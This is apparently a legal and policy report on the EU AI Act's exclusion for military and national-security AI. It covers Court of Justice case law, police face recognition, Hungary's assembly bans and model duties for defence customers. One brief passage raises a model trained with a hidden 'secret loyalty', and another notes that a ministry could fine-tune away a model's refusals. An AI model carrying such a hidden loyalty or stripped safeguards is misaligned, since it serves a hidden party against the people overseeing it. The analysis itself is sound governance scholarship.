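| A company builds it only for an army, which then uses it on protesters | None at the time of sale | Full |

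The European Commission describes an AI system sold to both the police and the army as "dual use". The provider must build the system to the standard required for police use, so the army receives software with the same documentation and controls, but it has no duty to operate those controls.

In the shopping-centre case, a civilian system falls outside the Act while the agency uses it for security. The words "with or without modification" mean the agency may also alter it. If the provider had included activity logs or a step at which a person must confirm each match, the agency could switch them off without breaching the Act. The provider would still have duties towards its civilian customers. Article 2(3) refers only to systems, so whether the company that made a general-purpose model inside the system still has any duties is a separate question.

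A military AI system comes under the Act when soldiers use it to help police a demonstration. Policing a protest is law enforcement or public security, and the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police, so soldiers who support the police are not exempt just because they are soldiers. The Commission expects the user to verify that the system complies with the Act before using it this way.

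Compliance would be difficult for an army. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that a repurposed military system would usually be high-risk and would need the EU's CE marking, which certifies that a product meets EU rules. They ask what guarantees that anyone would carry out those steps, and the Act provides little guarantee. The high-risk duties start only in December 2027. Until then, the main obstacle would be the Act's bans, including one in force since February 2025 that prohibits police, with exceptions, from using live biometric identification in public places.

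The army might also struggle to get the documentation. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation and explain known failures, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk. An arms manufacturer could also argue that the Act never applied to its sale and so cannot oblige it to help.

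Recital 24 does not require anyone to notify a regulator when a system moves from an excluded use to a covered one, or back. A commander who used a military surveillance system against an opposition party would bring it under the Act and probably breach the Act, but only the commander's own staff might know. Breaching product rules would also be a minor worry for a commander attempting a coup, which involves much more serious crimes.

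### How the exclusion grew, and the reasons for it

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year, Slovenia added national security to the exclusion while it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Slovenia justified the addition by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security is the sole responsibility of each member state.

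The Center proposed a much narrower clause, which would have excluded only operations with military or defence implications that military forces carried out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Any exemption for national security would have left other EU law in force. European Digital Rights, Access Now and several other campaign groups endorsed the proposal, but the exclusion in the Council's December 2022 position covered all "activities concerning military, defence or national security" and left out "exclusively". Negotiators restored the word to Article 2(3) in the final talks with the European Parliament, although the opening sentence of Recital 24 still lacks it. Since the article prevails over the recital, a company cannot use that sentence to avoid the stricter "exclusively" test.

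Recital 24 justifies the military and national-security parts of the exclusion differently. It bases the military part on Article 4(2) and on the special character of European defence policy, which public international law governs. The recital calls that law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. For the national-security part, it again cites the member states' sole responsibility, along with the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already apply.

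The treaty is a weaker reason for the exclusion than it appears. Constantino and van der Linden point out that the Court's 2020 ruling did not treat Article 4(2) as making EU law inapplicable to security measures, and they conclude that the treaty did not require this exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued that the Act would not have interfered with security policy, because it mostly requires products to be accurate, robust and secure. The Act's bans would have ruled out some surveillance methods altogether, but the argument holds for its product standards. The EU could probably have set minimum requirements for what companies sell to intelligence agencies and still left the agencies' operations to national law.

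International law is a reasonable framework for a foreign war but a poor one for a coup. The treaties that Constantino and van der Linden list, from the 1907 Hague Regulations to the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in armed conflict. The 1977 protocol on civil wars expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A nearly bloodless takeover such as Fujimori's in Peru would not amount to an armed conflict, so the laws of war would not protect the legislators his troops locked out. Human rights law would still apply, but Recital 24 does not mention it as a reason for the exclusion.

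Whether existing national rules are good enough depends on the country. Constantino and van der Linden write that a 2017 Dutch law, which requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy models, may come close to the Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy. They see no such assurance for states whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices. The operational argument is therefore less convincing for those states, where abuse is more likely.

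### What the Court of Justice counts as national security

The most important case law comes from disputes about telephone and internet records. Britain, France and Belgium had required communications companies to keep data on their customers' calls and locations, or to pass it to the authorities. Campaigners challenged these laws in national courts, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 6 October 2020 the Court gave two judgments, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*.

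The governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court rejected that argument. It held that EU law applies, and the Court can review the measure, whenever a state obliges private companies to process data for the state. It also held that only national law and human rights treaties apply if a state acts entirely through its own agencies.

The Court then defined national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and society's fundamental interests. That includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could badly undermine a country's "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures". In a partial win for the governments, the Court also allowed a state facing a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" to order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited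 time, provided that a court or an independent body can review the order.

Public security is a broader idea than national security, and EU law regulates it much more heavily. The Court distinguished the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat. Even serious crime and unrest are a general and permanent risk, whereas a national-security threat arises from specific circumstances. The Court repeated this in 2022, when it refused to let Ireland treat serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security.

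A judge can apply this distinction when reviewing a particular measure, but a software company can hardly apply it in advance. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that EU law describes both kinds of security as protecting the same fundamental interests. When a system goes on sale, nobody can know whether it will be used against threats that are foreseeable or merely permanent. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had earlier made a similar point, that developers will not build one system for use against drug gangs and another for bomb threats.

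In four other judgments the Court refused to let governments stretch security exceptions, and three of those cases involved elections, judges or a parliament:

- In April 2020 the Court ruled against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had refused to take in asylum seekers under an EU relocation scheme and cited public order and internal security. It held that exceptions of this kind must be read strictly, and that the state has to prove that it needs one.
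- In October 2022 the Court decided a Bulgarian case about filming the counting of votes. It held that EU data protection law covers the organisation of elections, even though that law also excludes national security.
- In June 2023 the Court ruled against Poland over a law that had tightened political control of its judges. Running the courts, it held, is not a national-security activity.
- In January 2024 the Court held that data protection law applied to an Austrian parliamentary committee that was investigating political influence over a domestic security service.

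Together these rulings cover much of what leaders do to entrench themselves. A government that used AI to rank judges by loyalty or to manage an election in its own favour would struggle to persuade the Court that it was protecting national security. None of the four rulings concerns the AI Act, but the European Commission uses the Court's definition of national security to explain Article 2(3) in its guidelines, and cites the Polish judgment of 2023 for the point about the courts.

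### Whether Article 2(3) conflicts with the case law

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court limited the national-security exception to purely governmental action, while the AI Act extends it to private companies. In Vogiatzoglou's view, the Court's case law is part of EU primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act, so a future ruling could make the exclusion conform to that case law. The drafting history gives some support to Vogiatzoglou's argument. After the 2020 judgments, member states put almost identical wording into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. The Commission later abandoned that proposal, and the AI Act was the member states' next opportunity to get such wording into law.

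The argument probably goes too far. In 2020 the Court was interpreting an existing directive whose rules already applied to communications companies. It did not decide that every later EU law must cover private companies working for security services, and lawmakers are normally free to give a new law a narrower scope. The Court's reading of a directive also doesn't automatically become primary law, which consists mainly of the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

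The facts also differ, because the communications companies were required to hand over their customers' data, while an AI company chooses to sell software to an army. The older directive also contained an exclusion for state security, which the Court read narrowly. It would be harder to read Article 2(3) that way, because lawmakers added the phrase "regardless of the type of entity", which the directive lacked.

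A strict reading of the clause's terms is more promising. The Court could uphold the exclusion for private contractors but hold that "national security" means a serious and specific threat, that "exclusively" allows no other purpose, and that the government must prove both. Governments would then find it much harder to extend the clause to policing or border control, which is what its critics fear most.

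No court appears to have ruled on Article 2(3) so far. *Beyond the Scope*, Laag's master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, found no case law on any part of the Act soon after it took effect. A test case may take a long time, because someone first has to discover that a security service used AI against them.

Vogiatzoglou also doubts that the exclusion will matter much in practice, because few security agencies can build advanced AI alone and suppliers will also want to sell to police forces and companies. On this view, suppliers would have to make one version that complies with the Act and another that does not, which might not be profitable. But under Recital 24, suppliers can sell a single compliant product to everyone, and the agency can use it, altered if necessary, outside the Act. Some companies also specialise in defence. Germany's Helsing, founded in 2021, develops AI mainly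 for armed forces, so the exclusion covers most of its market.

Vogiatzoglou argues more convincingly that other EU law limits the exclusion. If a security service's AI uses personal data that an internet company or a police force first collected, EU data protection law and the Charter can still apply.

### Who decides that a purpose is national security

When a provider describes what its system is for, it makes the first decision about whether Article 2(3) applies. A company that labels its product as exclusively military does not have to register it or show it to a regulator under the Act. The army or agency then makes its own decision each time it uses a system. The Commission and national regulators can challenge either decision, and the EU Court of Justice makes the final ruling if a case reaches it.

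Vogiatzoglou expects national practice to vary, depending on the political will of those who interpret the clause. Constantino and van der Linden add that countries use the term "national security" for different bodies, from secret services and military intelligence to police intelligence units. A government that wanted more freedom could move a task between these bodies and change the task's official description. This should make no legal difference, because the exclusion depends on purpose, but a regulator would still have to establish the real purpose, probably from classified files.

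The spyware Pegasus is an example of how this has already gone wrong in Europe. It takes over a target's phone, and its Israeli maker, NSO Group, sells it to governments to use against terrorists and serious criminals. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law cites it as a technology officially meant for national security that governments also used for law enforcement, with serious abuses. In Poland in 2019, someone used it to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone dozens of times while he was running the main opposition group's election campaign. State television later broadcast doctored versions of messages stolen from the phone.

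Pegasus is mainly a tool for hacking phones, but AI could then read everything on thousands of them. If an agency described this surveillance as protection against foreign interference, Article 2(3) would appear to exclude it from the Act. To show otherwise during an election campaign, a Polish regulator would have had to contradict its own government's account of a secret operation.

The exclusion assumes that the state is protecting the country against someone else. Under the Court's definition, a coup is a threat to national security because it destabilises the constitutional structures the definition covers, so stopping a coup would be a legitimate security purpose but carrying one out would not. However, people who seize power nearly always claim to be saving the state. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, he said he was defending the constitutional order against pro-North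 Korean "anti-state forces". A European leader who made the same claim would invoke almost exactly the interests the Court listed, and the soldiers and officials operating the AI would have to judge within hours whether to believe it.

Courts act too slowly to be of much use against a coup that will be over by morning. Poland's law on judges took effect in February 2020, and the EU Court of Justice gave its final ruling more than three years later. In the meantime, the Court ordered Poland to suspend parts of the law and fined it €1 million a day for failing to obey. Such pressure can work against entrenchment, which takes years and requires the government to stay in office and in the EU.

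Regulators may also struggle to check a government's claim that the exclusion covers its use of AI. The national authorities that enforce most of the Act belong to the state making the claim, and a leader who is removing checks on the executive may already have replaced the people who run them. The Commission is more independent and can take a member state to court, but it has no power to inspect an intelligence agency's computers under an Act that may not apply to them.

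Even the Act's strictest rules do not apply to excluded uses. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in its paper on the early drafts that governments could bring back banned systems by using them for national security. The European Commission has since confirmed this for live face recognition. The police may use it only in narrow circumstances and normally with prior authorisation, but an intelligence agency using the same cameras to gather intelligence needs no permission under the Act. National law may require permission, but a government with a loyal majority can change it.

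### The Council of Europe's convention and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies acting for them use AI. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and none African, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

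The convention treats national defence and national security separately, while the EU combines them. Its Article 3 excludes national defence completely. For national security, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that the state respects international law, including human rights law, and "its democratic institutions and processes". Constantino and van der Linden describe a December 2023 draft that limited the exemption to "essential" security interests, a word the final text dropped.

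The convention's condition about democratic institutions addresses the danger of a coup more directly than anything in Article 2(3), because a government that used AI to disable its parliament could not honestly claim the exemption. But a government can interpret "national security interests" at least as broadly as the EU's "exclusively" test allows, and the convention relies on its members reporting to each other, with no court of its own to reject that interpretation.

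South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after voting down President Yoon's declaration of martial law. The law took effect in January 2026. As in the EU, Article 4 excludes AI used solely for national defence or national security, but only if a presidential decree lists it. A published list makes the exclusion more predictable for companies, and AI that isn't listed stays under the law even if it serves a security purpose. But the president controls the list, so a president planning to do what Yoon attempted could widen it beforehand by decree, without a National Assembly vote.

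## What the AI Act requires of police and interior security forces

Police forces have no general exemption from the AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes national security, but preventing and prosecuting crime counts as law enforcement, which the Act regulates in more detail than most other work of government. These rules matter mainly for autocratic entrenchment. AI makes it cheaper for a government to weaken its opponents without cancelling elections, by watching them, identifying them at demonstrations and prosecuting them for offences it overlooks in its supporters.

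### Banned practices and live face recognition

Article 5 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, bans a short list of practices. Four of the bans affect police work:

- Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality. They may use it to support a human judgement based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.
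- Nobody may build a face-recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- Nobody may use faces or other biometric data to infer a person's political opinions, religion, race or trade union membership.
- Police may not use live biometric identification, such as face recognition, in places open to the public, except in three situations.

The ban on inferring political opinions has an exception that *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* words as "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A police force could read that as permission, although the preamble's example is only sorting images by hair or eye colour. The ban also covers only biometric data, so it does not stop anyone from inferring people's politics from their posts or their friends.

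Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes the serious crimes as a fixed list of offences that carry at least four years' imprisonment. The list includes terrorism and sabotage, which governments sometimes accuse opponents of.

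A member state must pass a law allowing live identification before its police can use it. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use. In an emergency, the police may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if approval is refused. They must also report every use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

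*Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI Act's bans specific to law enforcement rest on the EU's treaty powers over data protection, while the other bans rest on its powers over the internal market. The law enforcement bans therefore do not bind Denmark, which opted out of this area of EU law, and bind Ireland only in part.

The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them did not take effect until 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that member states were still designating the authorities that would enforce them.

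### High-risk police tools

*Annex III* of the Act, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. The list includes biometrics, so any face recognition that Article 5 permits is high-risk, including searches of recorded footage. A separate entry for law enforcement covers lie detectors, tools that evaluate evidence, predictions of who will offend or become a victim, and the profiling of people during an investigation.

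Many surveillance tools are not on the list. The European Commission has published examples of police tools on both sides of the line:

| Police use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Judging from facial micro-expressions whether a suspect's answers are credible | High-risk |
| Monitoring online posts and flagging users for possible extremist affiliation | High-risk |
| Singling out possible suspects from witness descriptions and personal data | High-risk |
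| Reading number plates to find a particular vehicle | Not on the list |
| Detecting running, raised arms or a fighting stance on video, without identifying anyone | Not on the list |
| Scoring neighbourhoods for crime, without profiling individuals | Not on the list |

The Commission acknowledges that number-plate data can lead to "surveillance overreach" if someone later reconstructs a person's movements from it. A system built to do that would probably count as high-risk because it profiles people. But a police force could buy plate readers for traffic control and combine their records with other data afterwards.

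Providers can also decide that a listed tool is not high-risk. Article 6(3), in Mishcon de Reya's text, allows this if the tool performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Any system that profiles people stays high-risk, so providers cannot exempt the tools most useful against opponents. A provider that decides a tool is not high-risk must write down its reasoning and register the system.

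The gap is wider for tax investigations. Under the Act's preamble, AI for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A government could therefore have the tax office, where these duties do not apply, use AI to check an opposition party's donors for irregularities and send only the promising cases to the police.

### Risk management, logs and human oversight

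The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and test the result. A company selling face recognition to a government with a record of harassing protesters would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the system being used for that purpose. But Article 9 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information. The company might design the system to require a case number before each search, but it would not have to refuse the sale.

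High-risk systems must also generate logs automatically. Face recognition logs record when each search took place, which database the officers used, which images produced a match and who checked the match. The police force must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

The force must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. For face recognition, Article 14 normally forbids any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule is the Act's closest equivalent to the human refusals that slowed the takeover in Seoul, because it keeps two officers involved in every identification. But a member state can exempt its police from the two-person check by passing a law that treats it as disproportionate.

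The rules for searching recorded footage are looser than those for live identification. Police searching for a particular suspect need approval from a court or another authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if verifiable facts link that person to the offence. Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

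Under the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union, these duties start on 2 December 2027, and police forces have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The regulation's preamble extends this grace period to new copies of a product if at least one copy was lawfully on the market before the start date and the design has not changed. A police force could therefore buy an unchanged surveillance product from 2027 in 2029 and use it for months without having to meet any of the high-risk duties.

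### Concessions that reduce what outsiders can see

The Act makes several concessions to the police, partly because they lobbied for them. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes an informal body of senior police officers called the European Clearing Board. According to a document that Statewatch obtained, the board's work "triggered important changes" in national governments' position, including on whether police must publicly disclose which AI systems they use.

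Article 46(1) allows a market surveillance authority to authorise the use of a specific high-risk system before the provider has finished the conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Springlex's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* (2024) lists the permitted grounds, including "exceptional reasons of public security". The authorisation is temporary, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. The authority notifies the Commission and other member states, which can object, but the notice may omit sensitive operational data, meaning details whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. In an urgent case, the police may start using the system before they request authorisation. Outsiders then have no completed assessment to examine while a government is claiming an emergency, which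 is when it most needs scrutiny.

Article 49(4) puts police, migration and border systems in a non-public section of the EU's database of high-risk AI. Only the Commission and the national supervising authorities can see this section, so a journalist or an opposition party cannot use it to find out which police force operates which system. Unlike the entries for other high-risk systems, these entries leave out the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the police force's fundamental rights impact assessment.

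Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. A police force has to describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and how people can complain. It normally sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Under a narrow exception in Article 27(3), the force may be exempt from sending them if the authority has allowed early use of the system under Article 46(1), but it still has to carry out the assessment. The police might then hold the only copy until an authority asked for it, because the database also omits the summary.

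### A gendarmerie and a domestic intelligence agency

France's Gendarmerie is part of the armed forces, although it has answered to the interior minister since 2009. One of its units guards nuclear weapons, and its mobile squadrons police demonstrations. If both used the same face-recognition software, the nuclear unit would have no duties under the Act because it would be using the software for defence. The squadrons would be using it for police work, so Article 5 would restrict live identification, and the high-risk rules would eventually cover searches of recordings. This boundary is fairly easy to check because a protest is visibly different from a weapons depot.

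The work of the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, is harder to divide between national security and law enforcement, because its officers gather intelligence on spies and terrorists but can also conduct criminal investigations and make arrests. The agency has used data-analysis software from the American company Palantir since 2016. Suppose an officer uses such software to link a suspected militant's phone, travel and bank records. Article 2(3) excludes the search from the Act if its declared purpose is to prevent an attack on the state. If the same officer runs the same search on the same data to build a case for prosecutors, it is profiling in a criminal investigation and therefore high-risk.

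Constantino and van der Linden warn that an intelligence tool could flag the wrong person and so lead to surveillance and a wrongful prosecution. A government could also do this deliberately to an opponent. It could keep the opponent's file on the intelligence side while it used the AI, and declare a criminal purpose only shortly before the arrest. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has no power of arrest, so it would have to hand the file to the police, which would leave a record in both organisations. In an agency that combines intelligence and police roles, the change of purpose may require only an entry in its own files.

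French law makes such a declaration easier, because it permits intelligence surveillance to prevent collective violence that would seriously harm public peace. Under the EU Court's stricter test, ordinary unrest is a matter of public security. The Act should therefore still apply, though outsiders might never learn of the search.

### Face recognition at banned assemblies in Hungary

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that violate the country's child-protection rules. The law allowed bans on LGBTQ rights events such as Pride, and a constitutional amendment followed in support, according to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*. Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that people who attended a banned event faced fines of up to €550.

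The same package widened police use of face recognition, which had been limited to infractions punishable by detention. *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, explains that the change extended it to every infraction, including jaywalking and attending a banned march.

Whether this broke the AI Act depends on whether police identified people in real time or afterwards, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025). Real-time identification would almost certainly be illegal, because attending a march is far less serious than the crimes on the Act's list. The Act's restrictions on identifying people from recorded footage had not yet started to apply.

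Campaigners argued that the Hungarian system in effect worked in real time. The Act's definition of real-time identification includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. EDRi's *Legal analysis* concludes that the new law violates the ban, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) warned that the authorities could identify participants in near real time. Campaign groups asked the Commission to take action against Hungary for breaching EU law, as Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reported. Their case is strong if officers could get matches during the march, but much weaker if results came days later.

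The rules that start in December 2027 might not have helped the marchers much. Police with a photograph of an unknown person at a banned event could argue that they needed no court approval because they were making a first identification from verifiable facts. That argument works only if the infraction counts as a criminal offence, which is uncertain. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice treated traffic offences in Latvia as criminal for data protection purposes, although they were administrative offences under Latvian law.

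Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite a police ban, with more than 100,000 people by most estimates, and the police later announced that they would not pursue participants. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the AI Act did. Organisers are easy to identify without face recognition, and by November some organisers of banned events were under criminal investigation, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee.

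### Whether these duties would expose or slow a government

The high-risk rules mainly guard against AI that is inaccurate, biased or badly supervised, but a government using AI against its opponents may also want it to be accurate. If police correctly identify a peaceful marcher, log the search and have two officers confirm the match, they have followed the rules, even if the law they are enforcing exists to suppress dissent. Selective prosecution can also comply, because police can use AI to find genuine offences in an opposition politician's accounts and nothing in the Act requires them to search the governing party's accounts too.

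The limits on live face recognition are a more serious obstacle, because they restrict what police can use it for and require outside approval. They would slow a government whose courts were still independent, but a leader who had already filled the courts with supporters would find approval easier to get.

National supervisors are vulnerable to the same pressure, although those that oversee police AI must be as independent as EU law requires data protection regulators to be. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. Each member state also decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities.

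The July 2026 amendment gave national supervisors more control over access to documents kept under the Act. Bodies that protect fundamental rights now have to request these documents through the market surveillance authority, but they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the police directly. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose provider also built the underlying model, but police forces that use those systems remain under national supervision.

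The Commission can still see the non-public register, which would give it some warning if a government began to acquire profiling tools on a large scale. The impact assessments and logs could also be used as evidence in court or after a change of government. But autocrats usually take years to entrench themselves, and police may be free to delete the logs after six months.

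## Whether the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply when the customer is an army

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models very probably apply when a company sells the same model to the public and to an army. Article 2(3) excludes military AI systems but does not mention models. The law is much less clear for a model that a company trains only for a defence ministry, and neither the courts nor the European Commission has settled the question.

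Whether these duties apply matters for coups because someone could give a model a secret loyalty while training it. An army that later bought the model would have no duty under the Act to check for secret loyalties, and the developer might be the only organisation with that duty.

### The wording of Article 2

Elsewhere in Article 2 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), lawmakers named models when they wanted to exclude them. Paragraph 6 excludes "AI systems or AI models" built solely for scientific research, and paragraph 8 uses the same phrase for development work before a product reaches the market. The military exclusion refers only to "AI systems". Likewise, Recital 24, on military uses, refers to systems, while Recital 25, on research, refers to both systems and models.

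A court would probably treat the omission of models from the military exclusion as deliberate, because negotiators were still changing Article 2(3) in the final talks and could have added models then. It could still be an oversight, since the exclusion dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal and negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later.

The structure of the Act supports the same reading. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the duties on models are distinct from those on systems and can fall on a different company. Recital 97 states that the model rules still apply when a model forms part of a system, so a company can't normally avoid them by delivering its model inside a larger product.

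Few commentators discuss military customers directly. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* says that generative AI on classified networks falls outside the Act but that the model provider's duties still apply. Modulos sells compliance services, so its view carries little legal weight. A legal commentary in French, *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), makes only the broader point that the Act may still affect defence despite the exclusion.

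### The case for exempting a military model

Under the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), nothing in the Act, including its rules on models, affects member states' competence over national security. A government could argue that a company supplying its army's AI is carrying out a national-security task, and that the Commission would interfere with the state's competence by demanding documents about a classified version or ordering a recall. The EU treaties also let a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

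This argument is strong for classified work but weak for a model anyone can buy, because testing such a model before release does not restrict the ministry. The Court of Justice has also been unwilling to read security exclusions broadly, including a similar one in EU data protection law, as Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog.

As Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains, a provider has duties only if it places its model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A sale to a ministry is commercial for the seller. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count copying a model onto "a customer's own infrastructure" as placing it on the market, and set no minimum number of customers. This weakens any claim by a company that a model it built under a confidential contract never reached a market.

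A company has the best argument for exemption when it puts its own model into its own military system and sells only the finished product. The Commission normally treats such a model as reaching the market when the system does. But the Act does not apply to the sale of an exclusively military system, so the company could argue that its model never legally reaches the market and the duties on it never begin. This argument works only if the company has not supplied the model in the EU in any other way.

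The Commission's guidelines do not discuss military customers. Nor does the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they meet their duties. But the code lets companies redact their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it. That may suggest the drafters expected some covered models to have security customers, although they may have been thinking of classified tests for weapons knowledge.

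### Which duties attach to three kinds of military model

The table assumes that the argument from the wording of Article 2 is correct. "Risk duties" are the additional duties on models above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

| Model | Provider's duties | When they start | Must the provider consider the army's use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public and to a ministry | All model duties, plus risk duties above the threshold | Risk duties from the start of training; the rest when the model reaches the market | Yes, as far as it can foresee |
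| Fine-tuned by the provider for a classified network | The original duties continue | New assessment before supply, if the change is material | Yes, but it may know little |
| Fine-tuned by the ministry or a contractor | New duties only after a very large modification | When the modified model reaches the market, or earlier for risk duties | The original provider should, as far as it can foresee |
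| Trained only for a ministry | None if the model is narrow; disputed if it is general-purpose | From the start of training, if risk duties apply | Yes, if risk duties apply |

If a company sells a model both to the public and to a defence ministry, the military sale neither adds to its duties nor removes any. Before the main training run, the company should estimate how much computing it will use, and if it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under the code, it then adopts a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. It must assess and reduce the risks for as long as the model is in use.

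The provider should also consider what the army might do with the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duty covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, and Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include use by others. Their code requires the provider to describe the model's expected uses and to test it with the tools it is likely to have. A company with a contract to supply a military headquarters could hardly leave out military use. Even if the Act does not regulate that use, the duty concerns the model's risks, and the code makes no exception for armies. The code lists "concentration of power" among the examples providers must draw on when identifying systemic risks, but not among the four risks they must always assess, so a provider could conclude that a coup is not a systemic risk of its model.

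**A version fine-tuned for a classified network.** Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes AI companies working with armed forces to fine-tune general commercial models on military data.

If the provider does this work itself, the European Commission regards the result as a later version of the same model. Under the code, the provider must update its report when the model's capabilities, behaviour or uses change materially. It must finish the new risk assessment before supplying a deliberately changed version. Removing the model's refusals to help with targeting would probably be a material change.

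A ministry or contractor that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25, enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A ministry could therefore remove the model's refusals on its own servers without anyone acquiring new duties as a provider. The Commission chose this threshold because the original provider cannot foresee how such large changes would affect the model's risks, which implies that the provider should consider smaller changes in advance.

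Many military models fall outside the general-purpose rules regardless of Article 2(3), because they can do only one kind of task. The Commission's examples of models not covered include one that only transcribes speech, even if its training used 10^24 operations. By the same reasoning, the rules would not cover a model that only recognises tanks in drone footage.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a narrow model that designs proteins and could help someone develop a biological weapon. They conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate it meaningfully, partly because the Commission's test for general-purpose models checks for human language.

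The hardest case is a large language model that a company trains for one ministry. All the arguments for exemption are strongest here, especially if the company delivers the model inside a finished military system. If the duties did apply, the provider's risk assessment would have to focus on military use, since the model would have no other. But a company that believed itself exempt would not notify the Commission, which might never learn that the model existed.

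A defence ministry could also train a model itself. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, and the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market if they affect people's rights. But applying the model duties to the ministry's secret project would come very close to regulating national security, and the Commission would probably lose a dispute over it.

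### What European armed forces buy

France's Mistral AI sells general-purpose models to civilian and military customers. It has a three-year framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026). The agreement gives the armed services access to Mistral's models, AI assistants and document-processing tools, including on their own premises. It also covers public bodies such as ONERA, the national aerospace research agency, and the CEA, whose work includes designing France's nuclear warheads.

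Mistral also has contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, but Space War reported in May 2026 that defence accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue. At least 85 per cent comes from other customers, so the company has a strong reason to keep its main models on the open market. Even specialist defence companies may rely on such suppliers. Helsing, for example, announced a partnership with Mistral in 2025.

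Mistral's smaller models could go into drones and other equipment. Such a model might stay below the threshold for risk duties even if Mistral had trained it to imitate a larger one (distillation), because the Commission does not count the computing used to train the larger model.

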